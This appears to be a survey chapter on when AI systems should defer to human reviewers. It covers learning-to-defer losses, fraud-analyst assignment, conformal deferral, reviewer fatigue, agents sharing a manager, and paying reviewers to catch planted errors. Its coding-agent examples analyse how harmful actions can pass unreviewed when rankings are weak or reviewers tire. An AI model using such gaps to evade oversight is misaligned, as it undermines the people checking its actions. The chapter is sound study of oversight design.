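Suppose that for a certain kind of case the answer is "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, and the human is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three shares $e^g/S$ are in the ratio 60 to 40 to 80, or about 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system asks. In general, the system asks exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer, which is the optimal rule when the cost of asking is zero.

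Real models have limited data and flexibility, so consistency does not determine which method works best. In 200 simulated problems, Mozannar and Sontag allowed only straight-line rules, which could not fit all the cases at once. A classifier that concentrated on cases where the human was weak did an average of 6.4 percentage points better than one trained to answer everything. But that gain came from a modified loss that ignores the correct answer on cases the human gets right, while the consistent version only matched the usual method.

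They also ran a test with answers from real people. CIFAR10H contains labels for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each labeled by about fifty people paid to do small tasks online. The researchers simulated an average annotator by drawing one of each photograph's labels at random, and used half of the photographs for training and half for testing. For the baseline, they trained one model to answer and another to predict whether the human would be right, and deferred to whichever was more confident.

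| Rule | Review rate | Errors left per 100 photographs | AI errors per 100 it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 20.5% | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Substitute loss, trained in two steps | 39.2% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Substitute loss, missing human labels predicted | 48.3% | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Annotator labels everything | 100% | 4.8 | – |

Per 100 photographs, the most accurate rule left 1.2 fewer errors than the baseline but needed 28 more human labels, or about 23 for each error removed. The rules sent different shares of the photographs to a human, so the table doesn't show which would do better with the same workload. It does show that more review can increase errors, since someone who labelled every photograph would make more mistakes than the AI and the annotator made together when the annotator labelled half.

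The choice of which cases a human sees also affects which people are harmed by mistakes. In another of the paper's experiments, an AI and a simulated moderator checked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The measure of bias was the gap in false alarms between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for the moderator alone, but 0.45 when the confidence baseline divided the work between them. An owner therefore has to measure fairness on the combined decisions.

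### The price of a review

The workload-error curve for the invented coding agent shows how much a ranking helps. An earlier example assumed that 15 of the agent's 20 harmful actions were among the 100 it ranked riskiest. This example assumes a weaker ranking, with 12 harmful actions in the top 100, 6 in the next 300 and 2 in the last 600. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, and the agent carries out everything it doesn't send for review.

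| Actions, riskiest first | Harmful actions | Errors removed per 100 reviews | Errors left after this group | Net value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 46.1 |
| Next 300 | 6 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Last 600 | 2 | 0.27 | 4.0 | −0.7 |

With random selection, 18.4 errors would remain after 100 reviews and 13.6 after 400. The last column uses the same costs as before: 500 for a harmful action, 20 for blocking a sound one and 1 for a review. Reviewing the first 400 actions reduces the daily loss from 10,000 to about 3,580. Reviewing the other 600 removes another 1.6 errors but raises the loss to 3,980. The best review rate is therefore 40%.

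Suppose the reviewer has time for only 250 actions a day. The agent can stay within the limit by acting as if each review cost 6.0 more than it does. With this surcharge, the first 100 actions are still well worth reviewing, the next 300 are only just worth it, and the last 600 aren't. The agent therefore sends the reviewer the first 100 and a random 150 of the next 300. The surcharge raises the break-even risk from 0.5% to 2%. The surcharge is also the most the owner should pay, on top of the usual cost, for one more review. If the limit were above 400, extra reviews would be worth nothing and the surcharge would disappear.

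The curve counts only harmful actions that go through, which can make the riskiest cases look like better candidates for review than they are. At a 12% risk, an agent that can block actions on its own should block all of the first 100 if nobody is available to check them, because blocking them leads to a loss of 1,760, compared with 6,000 for allowing them. Reviewing one of these actions instead of blocking it reduces the loss by only 3.7, compared with 6.0 for a review in the next group. With 100 reviews a day, reviewing the riskiest 100 brings the total loss to 5,388, while blocking those and reviewing 100 from the next group brings it to 5,158.

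### Several reviewers with limited time

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the same idea of a price works for any number of people and AI systems. They give each one a fixed share of the cases. If $\mu_a(x)$ is the probability that decision-maker $a$ is right about case $x$, the best policy gives the case to whoever has the highest value of

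$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the price of $a$'s time. With one human and one AI, the human gets the cases where their advantage over the AI is largest, until their share is used up.

In the melanoma example, if the doctor has to take half of the 200 cases, random assignment leads to about 43 errors and the best policy leads to 31. If a hospital required her to take three quarters, even the best policy would lead to 36 errors, because she would have to take 50 cases where the software does better. Wu and colleagues also give a method that learns the accuracies and prices as cases arrive. They report gains over random assignment in tests with human annotators, classifiers and language models.

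Fraud teams face a practical version of this problem. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe a system called DeCCaF, developed mainly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge the application correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per application.
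3. A solver takes a whole batch, such as a day's applications, and finds the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions that keeps everyone within their limit. The first two models give more weight to costly mistakes during training.

Most earlier methods needed every expert's opinion on every training case. They also built any penalty for deferring to a human into training, so they could not easily adjust when an analyst took a day off. DeCCaF applies limits on analysts' workloads only in its third step.

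DeCCaF trains its classifier separately from its assignment rule. Mozannar and Sontag favour training them together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues reply that such a classifier is weakest on the cases it has learned to leave to people, and would have to decide those cases whenever too few people were available.

The tests used a public dataset of one million artificial applications based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model, set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, first picked out suspicious ones. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier then each decided about a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts reviewed about 90% of alerts, or roughly 5% or 14% of all applications. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The "separate models" baseline adapts a method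 by Verma and colleagues that models each analyst separately and picks the best one who still has time.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
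| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

In the second row, assigning 90 reviews at random lowers the cost by about 0.6 compared with the classifier alone, while assigning the same number with DeCCaF lowers it by about 1.2. Choosing which analyst reviews which case therefore doubles the benefit of the analysts' work, but it still takes about 76 reviews to save the cost of one missed fraud.

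In the first row, where wrong rejections carried a small penalty, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. Its estimates of which analyst would be right were worse than random guesses. A rule that assigns cases by people's strengths stops helping when it can't predict those strengths.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, also work with experts who have each labelled only some of the training cases. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and retraining the model on those estimates. A constraint during training controls how the work is divided among the experts and the AI. They report that the method matches or beats earlier ones on synthetic and real datasets.

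*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also extends the substitute loss to several experts. It proves guarantees for the specific family of models being trained, whereas ordinary consistency assumes a model that can represent any rule.

### Conformal deferral

All these methods have to learn from many examples of what the experts get right. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a deferral rule by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's answer into a set of plausible answers. The version they use most works like this:

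1. The owner sets aside some calibration cases with known answers. Each one gets a score that is high if the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
2. The owner picks an error allowance $\alpha$, such as 10%, and finds the score that about 90% of the calibration cases do not exceed.
3. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose score is within that limit.
4. If the list has exactly one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise it asks a person.
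5. To choose the person, it looks at each expert's past cases where both the correct answer and the expert's answer are on the list. It picks the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases.

The last step can find a specialist, such as a dermatologist who is mediocre overall but the best at telling apart the two conditions left on the list.

The guarantee is that the list contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

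$$P\big(y \in \Gamma_\alpha(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\Gamma_\alpha(x)$ is the list for case $x$. It is an average over all cases, and it assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random split of one dataset satisfies this.

The guarantee means that unreviewed errors make up at most 10% of all cases on average. It does not ensure that 90% of the answers the system accepts are right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 cases have one answer on the list and 400 have several. If all 400 longer lists contain the correct answer and 100 of the single answers are wrong, the 90% guarantee is met exactly, but one in six of the answers accepted without review is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system asks for review or cover mistakes by the experts.

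A larger $\alpha$ usually shortens the lists and reduces the number of reviews, but leaves more errors unreviewed. Bary and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the highest overall accuracy on a separate set of cases, rather than one meant to keep errors below a limit fixed in advance.

They tested the method with three image models on CIFAR10-H and on HAM10000, a set of 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. They simulated the nine skin experts, with accuracies from 14% (the same as guessing) to 80%. The baselines were two methods that learn to defer to several experts, each with and without a pre-trained classifier.

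| Dataset | Labels per expert, conformal method | Labels per expert, learned methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H | 1,500 | 50,000 | Accuracy comparable to the baselines |
| HAM10000 | 840 | 8,000 | More accurate than every baseline with two of the three models |

Training time was also about a hundred times shorter. These comparisons cover accuracy and the labels needed for setup. An owner who wants to reduce daily review work would also need the review rate behind each accuracy figure, since a method can gain accuracy by asking for review more often.

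### When confidence is wrong

Chow's rule is the best possible only if the probabilities are exact. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes it as inappropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, which every trained model does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities prevent the rule from giving the best trade-off and proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. For example, software that labels satellite images might report 90% confidence for both roads and rivers but be right on 95% of the roads and only 75% of the rivers. Separate thresholds would allow it to send the rivers to a person and label the roads itself, instead of treating both the same as a single threshold does.

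Another reply, from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, is that the system doesn't need exact probabilities. With $c = 0.2$, it only has to determine whether the probability of "yes" is above 80%, below 20% or in between. A model can learn to do this without estimating the exact probability.

Both replies help with cases like those in the training data, but unfamiliar cases are harder. Suppose 50 of the coding agent's 1,000 daily actions start using a tool it has never seen. It rates each of them at 0.1% risk, but 20% are harmful. All 50 land in the last group, and the 10 harmful ones go through unreviewed. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would send nearly everything to the reviewer. The conformal guarantee fails here too, since the new actions aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

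The methods in the previous section are better suited to this problem. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm sends a case to a human when it differs too much from earlier ones, which works only if the case description shows that the tool is new. KL-PBD sends a case when there is too little evidence about its confidence level. It would miss the new actions if they shared a level with older actions that had a good record, so it works only if they have a level of their own. Random review needs neither condition. A 10% sample of the actions the agent kept would include, on average, one of the ten harmful ones each day.

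### When the human is a simulation

Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, because researchers rarely have a large dataset in which several experts have judged the same cases. Instead, they take a dataset with known answers and generate the experts' mistakes. In one common design, which Mozannar and Sontag used for some of their tests, the expert is always right on certain categories and guesses on the rest. A system can learn when to defer to such an expert just by recognising the category.

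The designer also decides how useful the expert will be. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) created ten experts, each perfect on about 80% of the categories, and paired them with a deliberately weak classifier. They explain that a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak, and that nearly perfect experts make the classifier redundant. Their settings fall between these extremes, where deferral helps. Such a test can show that a method finds the benefit when there is one, but not how large it would be with real reviewers.

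Alves and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such experts are too simple, and respond by making the experts' mistakes depend on the details of the case. In simplified notation, each analyst misses a fraud with probability $\sigma(b_1 + s z)$ and rejects a legitimate application with probability $\sigma(b_0 - s z)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The score $z$ measures how innocent the application looks to that analyst. It can depend on the alert model's own score, so analysts may share some of the model's mistakes. The parameter $s$ sets how strongly $z$ affects the error probabilities, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ set the basic error rates.

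These analysts are more realistic, but the designers still set how well they performed. They required each analyst to do better, on average, than a rule that rejects every alert, and then adjusted the error rates to produce a chosen average cost. With the 5% alert setting, the average detection rate was about 97% when the cost of a wrong rejection was lowest, 83% at the middle cost and 51% at the highest. Part of the difference between the rows of the DeCCaF table therefore comes from differences between the analysts.

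It is better to use real people's labels, as with CIFAR10-H, though recognising a cat in a photograph is very different from judging a fraud alert or a shell command. Even with these labels, the simulated annotator's error rate for a photograph doesn't depend on how many others they have just seen. FALCON, a model of tired reviewers covered in the next section, drops that assumption.

A deployed system can replace the simulation with its own records, but the assignment rule distorts them. If DeCCaF sends the hardest applications to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse than it should, and employers routinely evaluate analysts on such records. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally sending every analyst some randomly chosen cases. The results would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining as the analysts' behaviour changes.

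## Models of reviewers who tire, are shared or have little reason to look

The rules in the previous section treat each reviewer's accuracy as fixed. DeCCaF limits how many applications an analyst receives, but assumes that the analyst judges the last one of the day as well as the first. In practice, one question can affect the answer to the next. It may tire the reviewer or keep another agent waiting. If the AI is nearly always right, the question also adds to a long run of cases with no errors, which gives the reviewer little reason to look closely.

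### A reviewer who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a deferral system called FALCON on simulated reviewers whose accuracy depends on how much they have already done. With the symbols simplified, a reviewer who has seen $n$ cases in a session is right with probability

$$w(n) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\,(n/n_{\text{peak}})^2 & \text{if } n \le n_{\text{peak}} \\[4pt] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(n - n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{if } n > n_{\text{peak}}. \end{cases}$$

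The first line is a warm-up, during which accuracy rises from $w_0$ to its peak. The second is a decline towards a base level, with $k$ setting how steep it is and $n_{\text{mid}}$ marking the point where it is steepest. In a session of 200 cases, one of the paper's example curves gives these values:

| Cases reviewed so far | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

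Only cases sent to the reviewer increase $n$, which resets to zero at the start of each session, as if the reviewer had slept.

Fatigue lowers the value of a question asked early in the day. Suppose the system is going to send a reviewer 75 cases and considers adding one near the start, when the reviewer is almost never wrong. Every later case would move one place down the accuracy curve, so the reviewer's expected number of right answers would rise by only about 0.84, the accuracy at the 76th place. The extra case is therefore worth sending only if the AI has less than an 84% chance of getting it right. A rule based only on the reviewer's present accuracy would send far too many cases.

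FALCON learns its rule by reinforcement learning, which means trying out decisions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward:

1. The simulation draws a sequence of images and a reviewer with randomly chosen curve parameters.
2. For each image, the system takes the image and the reviewer's workload so far as input, and assigns the image to the AI or the reviewer. If the reviewer gets it, the workload rises by one.
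3. Each right answer earns a reward of 1, whoever gave it.
4. After a batch of sessions, training adjusts the rule towards higher reward, minus a penalty if the reviewer's share of the cases was outside set limits.

The penalty adjusts itself. If $J$ is the average share of cases sent to the reviewer, $d$ is the upper limit and $\alpha$ is a step size, the weight on exceeding the limit changes after each batch to

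$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J - d)\big).$$

One weight grows for as long as the system asks for review too often, and a second grows for as long as it asks too seldom. Adjusting the first weight this way finds, by trial and error, the surcharge that kept the coding agent within 250 reviews a day. The researchers set the limits on the reviewer's share of cases at 55% and 65%, to leave about 40% to the AI.

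The experiments compared FALCON with four earlier methods on photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), slides of colon tissue (Chaoyang), photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) and microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone). The table gives accuracy averaged over all coverage levels, from the reviewer deciding every case to the AI deciding every case.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | FALCON |
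|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Chaoyang | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Flickr10K | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| MiceBone | 84.6% | 86.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was ahead at every coverage level on all four datasets. On Chaoyang and MiceBone, its lead was clearest at high coverage, where the AI decides most cases. They also tested it on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of reviewer, without retraining it for any of them.

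| Reviewer | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy throughout | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Tires normally | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps | 67.5% | 71.7% |

With the first kind of reviewer, who was tireless, splitting the cases between human and AI did no better than giving them all to one or the other. The classifier was right only 65% of the time, so the reviewer could do all the work. With the other two kinds, splitting the cases did better than using either the human or the AI alone.

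It is less clear that FALCON's lead over the other methods comes from managing fatigue. In the simulation, a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the number of cases seen, so any two rules that send the same number in a session get the same expected number of right answers from the reviewer. If every method was tested with the same reviewers, a lead at equal coverage must come from leaving the AI the cases it gets right, or from spreading the deferrals more evenly over sessions. A fatigue curve determines how many cases to send. The order would matter too if some mistakes were more serious than others, because the cases with the most at stake should then be sent while the reviewer is fresh.

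In one test, the researchers replaced their invented curves with a published one for radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. The reviewer was still simulated, and it answered questions about colon tissue rather than mammograms.

### When every request wears the reviewer down

FALCON sends the reviewer images to label, and Turan applies the same idea to approval prompts. He uses the 125 coding-agent actions from the first section, on which three language models standing in for reviewers disagreed. His automatic guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. Turan labelled the actions himself and counted 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or an outright block. The guard was poor at telling these from the rest, and to let no dangerous action through it had to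 escalate nearly every safe one as well.

With a perfect reviewer, that would be the right policy. Turan set the cost of missing the worst actions at 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the cheapest threshold then escalated almost everything. He next replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability at the $\ell$-th review is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\big).$$

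This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the rate falls to 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that pass, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass at full escalation |
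|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Turan says this pattern follows directly from the fatigue he assumed and is not a finding about real people. The majority verdict of the three language models matched his own label 74% of the time.

An invented example with the same formula shows how extra requests can lead a reviewer to stop fewer dangerous actions. In it, 100 actions arrive in random order and 40 are dangerous, including 34 in the half that the guard rates riskier. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops about 30 dangerous actions if the guard escalates only the riskier half, but about 22 if it escalates everything. The other half adds 6 dangerous actions and 44 harmless ones, and the harmless ones use up the reviewer's attention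 before many of the dangerous ones arrive. If the other half had been just as dangerous as the riskier half, escalating it too would have stopped more harm.

The speed of the decline matters even more. In the same example, full escalation is the better policy if each review past capacity lowers reliability by less than about 0.65 percentage points. Turan assumes a loss of 2 points. The radiologists' curve that Zhang and colleagues borrowed falls by 12 points over 100 readings, or 0.12 points per reading. Approving shell commands is very different from reading mammograms, and people may well tire of it faster. But nobody has measured the rate for this kind of work, so an owner who cut back on escalation because of this simulation would be relying on an untested assumption.

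### Several agents sharing one person

A question can also use up a reviewer's time without making them less accurate. Someone who runs several agents at once can answer only one at a time. KL-PBD's queue already penalizes each new query for the wait it adds. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, add the choices of whether an agent should look for the answer itself and which agent's question the person should answer first.

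Their running example is a manager with several purchasing agents, each of which lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each time period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating costs. It can also submit a question, which waits while the agent continues to search or work. In each period, the manager is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. If the agent finds the fact before the manager answers, it withdraws its question.

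A failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the fact isn't in the records. Let $p$ be the initial probability that it is there, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if so. After $k$ failures, the next search succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 30% for the first search, then 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

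Consider an agent that has finished all its other work and is waiting for an answer. If $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $\eta$ the cost of the manager's time to answer and $c$ the cost of a search, another search is worthwhile when

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

A successful search saves the manager from having to answer and the agent from waiting an average of $1/a$ periods. If $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the cost of interrupting the manager is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the cost is 8, it should ask after three failed searches.

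An agent with other work to do can sometimes do better by asking sooner. An idle agent wastes time while it waits, so it may as well search first. An agent that still has costs to calculate can do that while the manager answers, whereas searching would delay the calculation. In one of the paper's examples, giving the agent one unit of other work makes it better to ask more often, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

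#### Why the agents need a common plan

Wang and colleagues prove that no formula for scoring each agent's question by its own urgency and uncertainty can always identify the one the manager should answer first. In their example, the manager is always available. Task A has a penalty of 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B has a penalty of 1 per period and a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total penalty of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first.

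Now add task C, which costs 0.5 per period and needs a fact that isn't in the records. The manager should now answer B first, for a total of 7.36 compared with 7.65, even though A and B haven't changed. If the manager answers A while a search runs for B, there is a 90% chance that both B and C will still need an answer. If the manager answers B while a search runs for A, the search will probably find A's answer, which leaves the manager free for C.

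The exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks, so the researchers approximate it. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it has the manager to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they share the manager. The difference,

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j,$$

is the price of sharing attention between those two tasks. If neither fact can be found by searching and no other work remains, it is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by $a$. For delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager who is available half the time, that is 2, because the less urgent task waits two periods longer on average.

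The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) estimates the future cost of all tasks by adding up every $V_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. Wang and colleagues prove that PCP is optimal when at most two facts are missing, and that its cost is at most twice the optimum when only the manager can supply the missing facts.

They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to solve exactly.

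| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Best policy for each task on its own | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| PCP | 0.07% | – |

PCP's costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of the standard rules in the first three rows. Most of that saving doesn't depend on coordination, since a policy that weighs searching against asking separately for each task comes within about 1% of the optimum. Coordination becomes more valuable as more agents compete for the same person. PCP's saving over this simpler policy rises from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. When both policies used an estimate of the manager's availability that was 0.2 too low, the simpler policy did slightly better.

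In another test, language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. Its advantage over the policy that ignores other tasks was largest, at 11%, when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive. That figure is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the advantage varied widely between them. The agents made no mistakes, and the scripted manager always gave the right answer, however many questions it had already answered.

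### Paying someone to look closely

A reviewer who is rested and available may still not look, because checking takes effort and the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which paying someone to check an AI system properly costs more as the system becomes more reliable. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

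In the model, the AI is wrong with probability $p$. The reviewer chooses a level of effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe and which costs the reviewer $c(e)$. If the AI is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects the mistake with probability $q(e)$. The final output is therefore right with probability $1 - p + p\,q(e)$. If the employer pays $R$ for each right output, the reviewer's expected gain is

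$$R\,\big(1 - p + p\,q(e)\big) - c(e).$$

A reviewer who cares only about this gain raises their effort until a little more would cost as much as it earned. That happens when $R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e)$, so the employer has to pay

$$R = \frac{c'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}.$$

Halving the AI's error rate doubles the required pay, because the reviewer earns $R$ on most cases without looking, and effort makes a difference only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

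The paper illustrates its remedy with $q(e) = e$ and $c(e) = e^2/2$, and the same functions show how large the problem is. A reviewer who catches half of the errors spends effort worth 0.125 on each case, however reliable the AI is. The table compares the pay needed to induce this effort with the damage the effort prevents, assuming that each uncaught error does 500 in damage, as in the running example. The last column previews the remedy.

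| AI error rate | Damage prevented per case | Pay per case, based on accuracy | Pay per case, based on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 5 | 24.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

At a 2% error rate, effort worth 0.125 would prevent damage of 5, but the employer would have to pay almost 25 to get that effort. The employer therefore does better without the review, even though the review is worth far more than the effort it takes.

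Checking a random sample of the reviewer's work doesn't solve this, because someone who approves everything will be right on 98% of the sample. Yin and colleagues prove that more complex schemes also fail, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, and the payment depends only on which outputs were right and never falls when more of them are, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$. This is much slower growth than $1/p$, but it is still unlimited as $p$ approaches zero.

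The proofs assume that pay can't be negative. If an employer could fine a reviewer who didn't mind risk, it could sustain the same effort at a modest average cost by combining a large reward for right answers with an equally large fixed charge, though few people would accept such a contract.

The remedy in the paper is to plant errors and pay for catching them. The system replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a share $\rho$ of cases, and the reviewer earns a bonus $b$ for each of these that they correct. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the condition becomes

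$$\rho\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e),$$

and $p$ has disappeared. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of 10, the reviewer again catches half of the errors. The average bonus is 0.25 per case, whatever the AI's own error rate.

Planting errors works only if the reviewer can't tell them from ordinary cases. An employer can create them by altering the AI's output, which is easy on a large scale but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse real mistakes that reviewers have corrected, which look natural but may be in short supply. Planted errors also take up reviewers' attention. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, errors planted in 5% of cases outnumber the real ones.

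Selective review also eases the problem, because it raises the error rate among the cases a person sees. In the previous section, 12% of the coding agent's 100 riskiest actions were harmful. If the reviewer saw only those 100, pay based on accuracy would fall from 24.75 to about 3.9 per case. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research similarly recommends AI systems with predictable weak points, so that people know where to look. It adds that firms might otherwise sensibly delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

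The summary also says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is an untested assumption of the mathematics. In the model, money is the reviewer's only reason to look, whereas a radiologist may also care about the patient and could be sued for a missed tumour.

### Reviewers whose skill drifts

A reviewer's accuracy can rise as well as fall over a working day, and a designer may not know the pattern in advance. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns the pattern from the reviewer's record. Its ideal rule is the one in the previous section, except that it uses the reviewer's current chance of being right instead of a fixed one.

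One version learns a separate deferral rule for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. The network's inputs include the most recent available record of whether the reviewer was right, which can exist only for cases the system deferred.

In the first test, simulated reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled photographs for CIFAR-10H. The researchers also replayed the 200 answers each person had actually given. The table compares a standard deferral system, which ignores time, with the recurrent version.

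| Annotator | Standard system | Recurrent version | Gain with the annotator's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

With so few real answers, the third gain could be due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, the reviewer's accuracy followed a pattern taken from a study of radiology residents over a working week. The chance that the combined system scored an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 79% to 84%. The researchers had exaggerated the drift to make the differences between methods easier to see, so the size of this gain is weak evidence of how much hospitals would gain. In a test on tweets that might contain hate speech, which used three invented patterns of reviewer accuracy, the combined system's accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

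The reviewer's recent record mattered less than the time of day. Without feedback on whether the reviewer had been right, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points on the photographs, because it had mostly learned a daily pattern in reviewer accuracy from its training data. Feedback helped more when a simulated reviewer departed from that pattern, but it added only about 0.6 points even when the reviewer's accuracy suddenly fell by 15 points.

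Because feedback is selective, a system that stops deferring to a reviewer who is having a bad hour gets no evidence when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check, much as inspectors following Dodge's plan keep inspecting a sample.

### What only human data can settle

The replayed answers are the closest these tests come to a working reviewer. But the annotators labelled every photograph in their sessions, with no AI choosing which ones they saw. Their records can show how accuracy changed over a session, but not whether the annotators would have stayed more accurate if a system had sent them half as many photographs. A larger dataset of the same kind would have the same limit.

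FALCON and the drift model give opposite answers to that question. In FALCON, the reviewer's accuracy falls with the number of cases reviewed, so asking less in the morning keeps accuracy higher in the afternoon. In the drift model, accuracy falls as the day goes on, however many cases are reviewed, so asking less in the morning leaves the reviewer's more accurate hours unused. Each policy is correct under its simulation's assumption, but neither simulation can show which assumption fits a person who approves an agent's commands.

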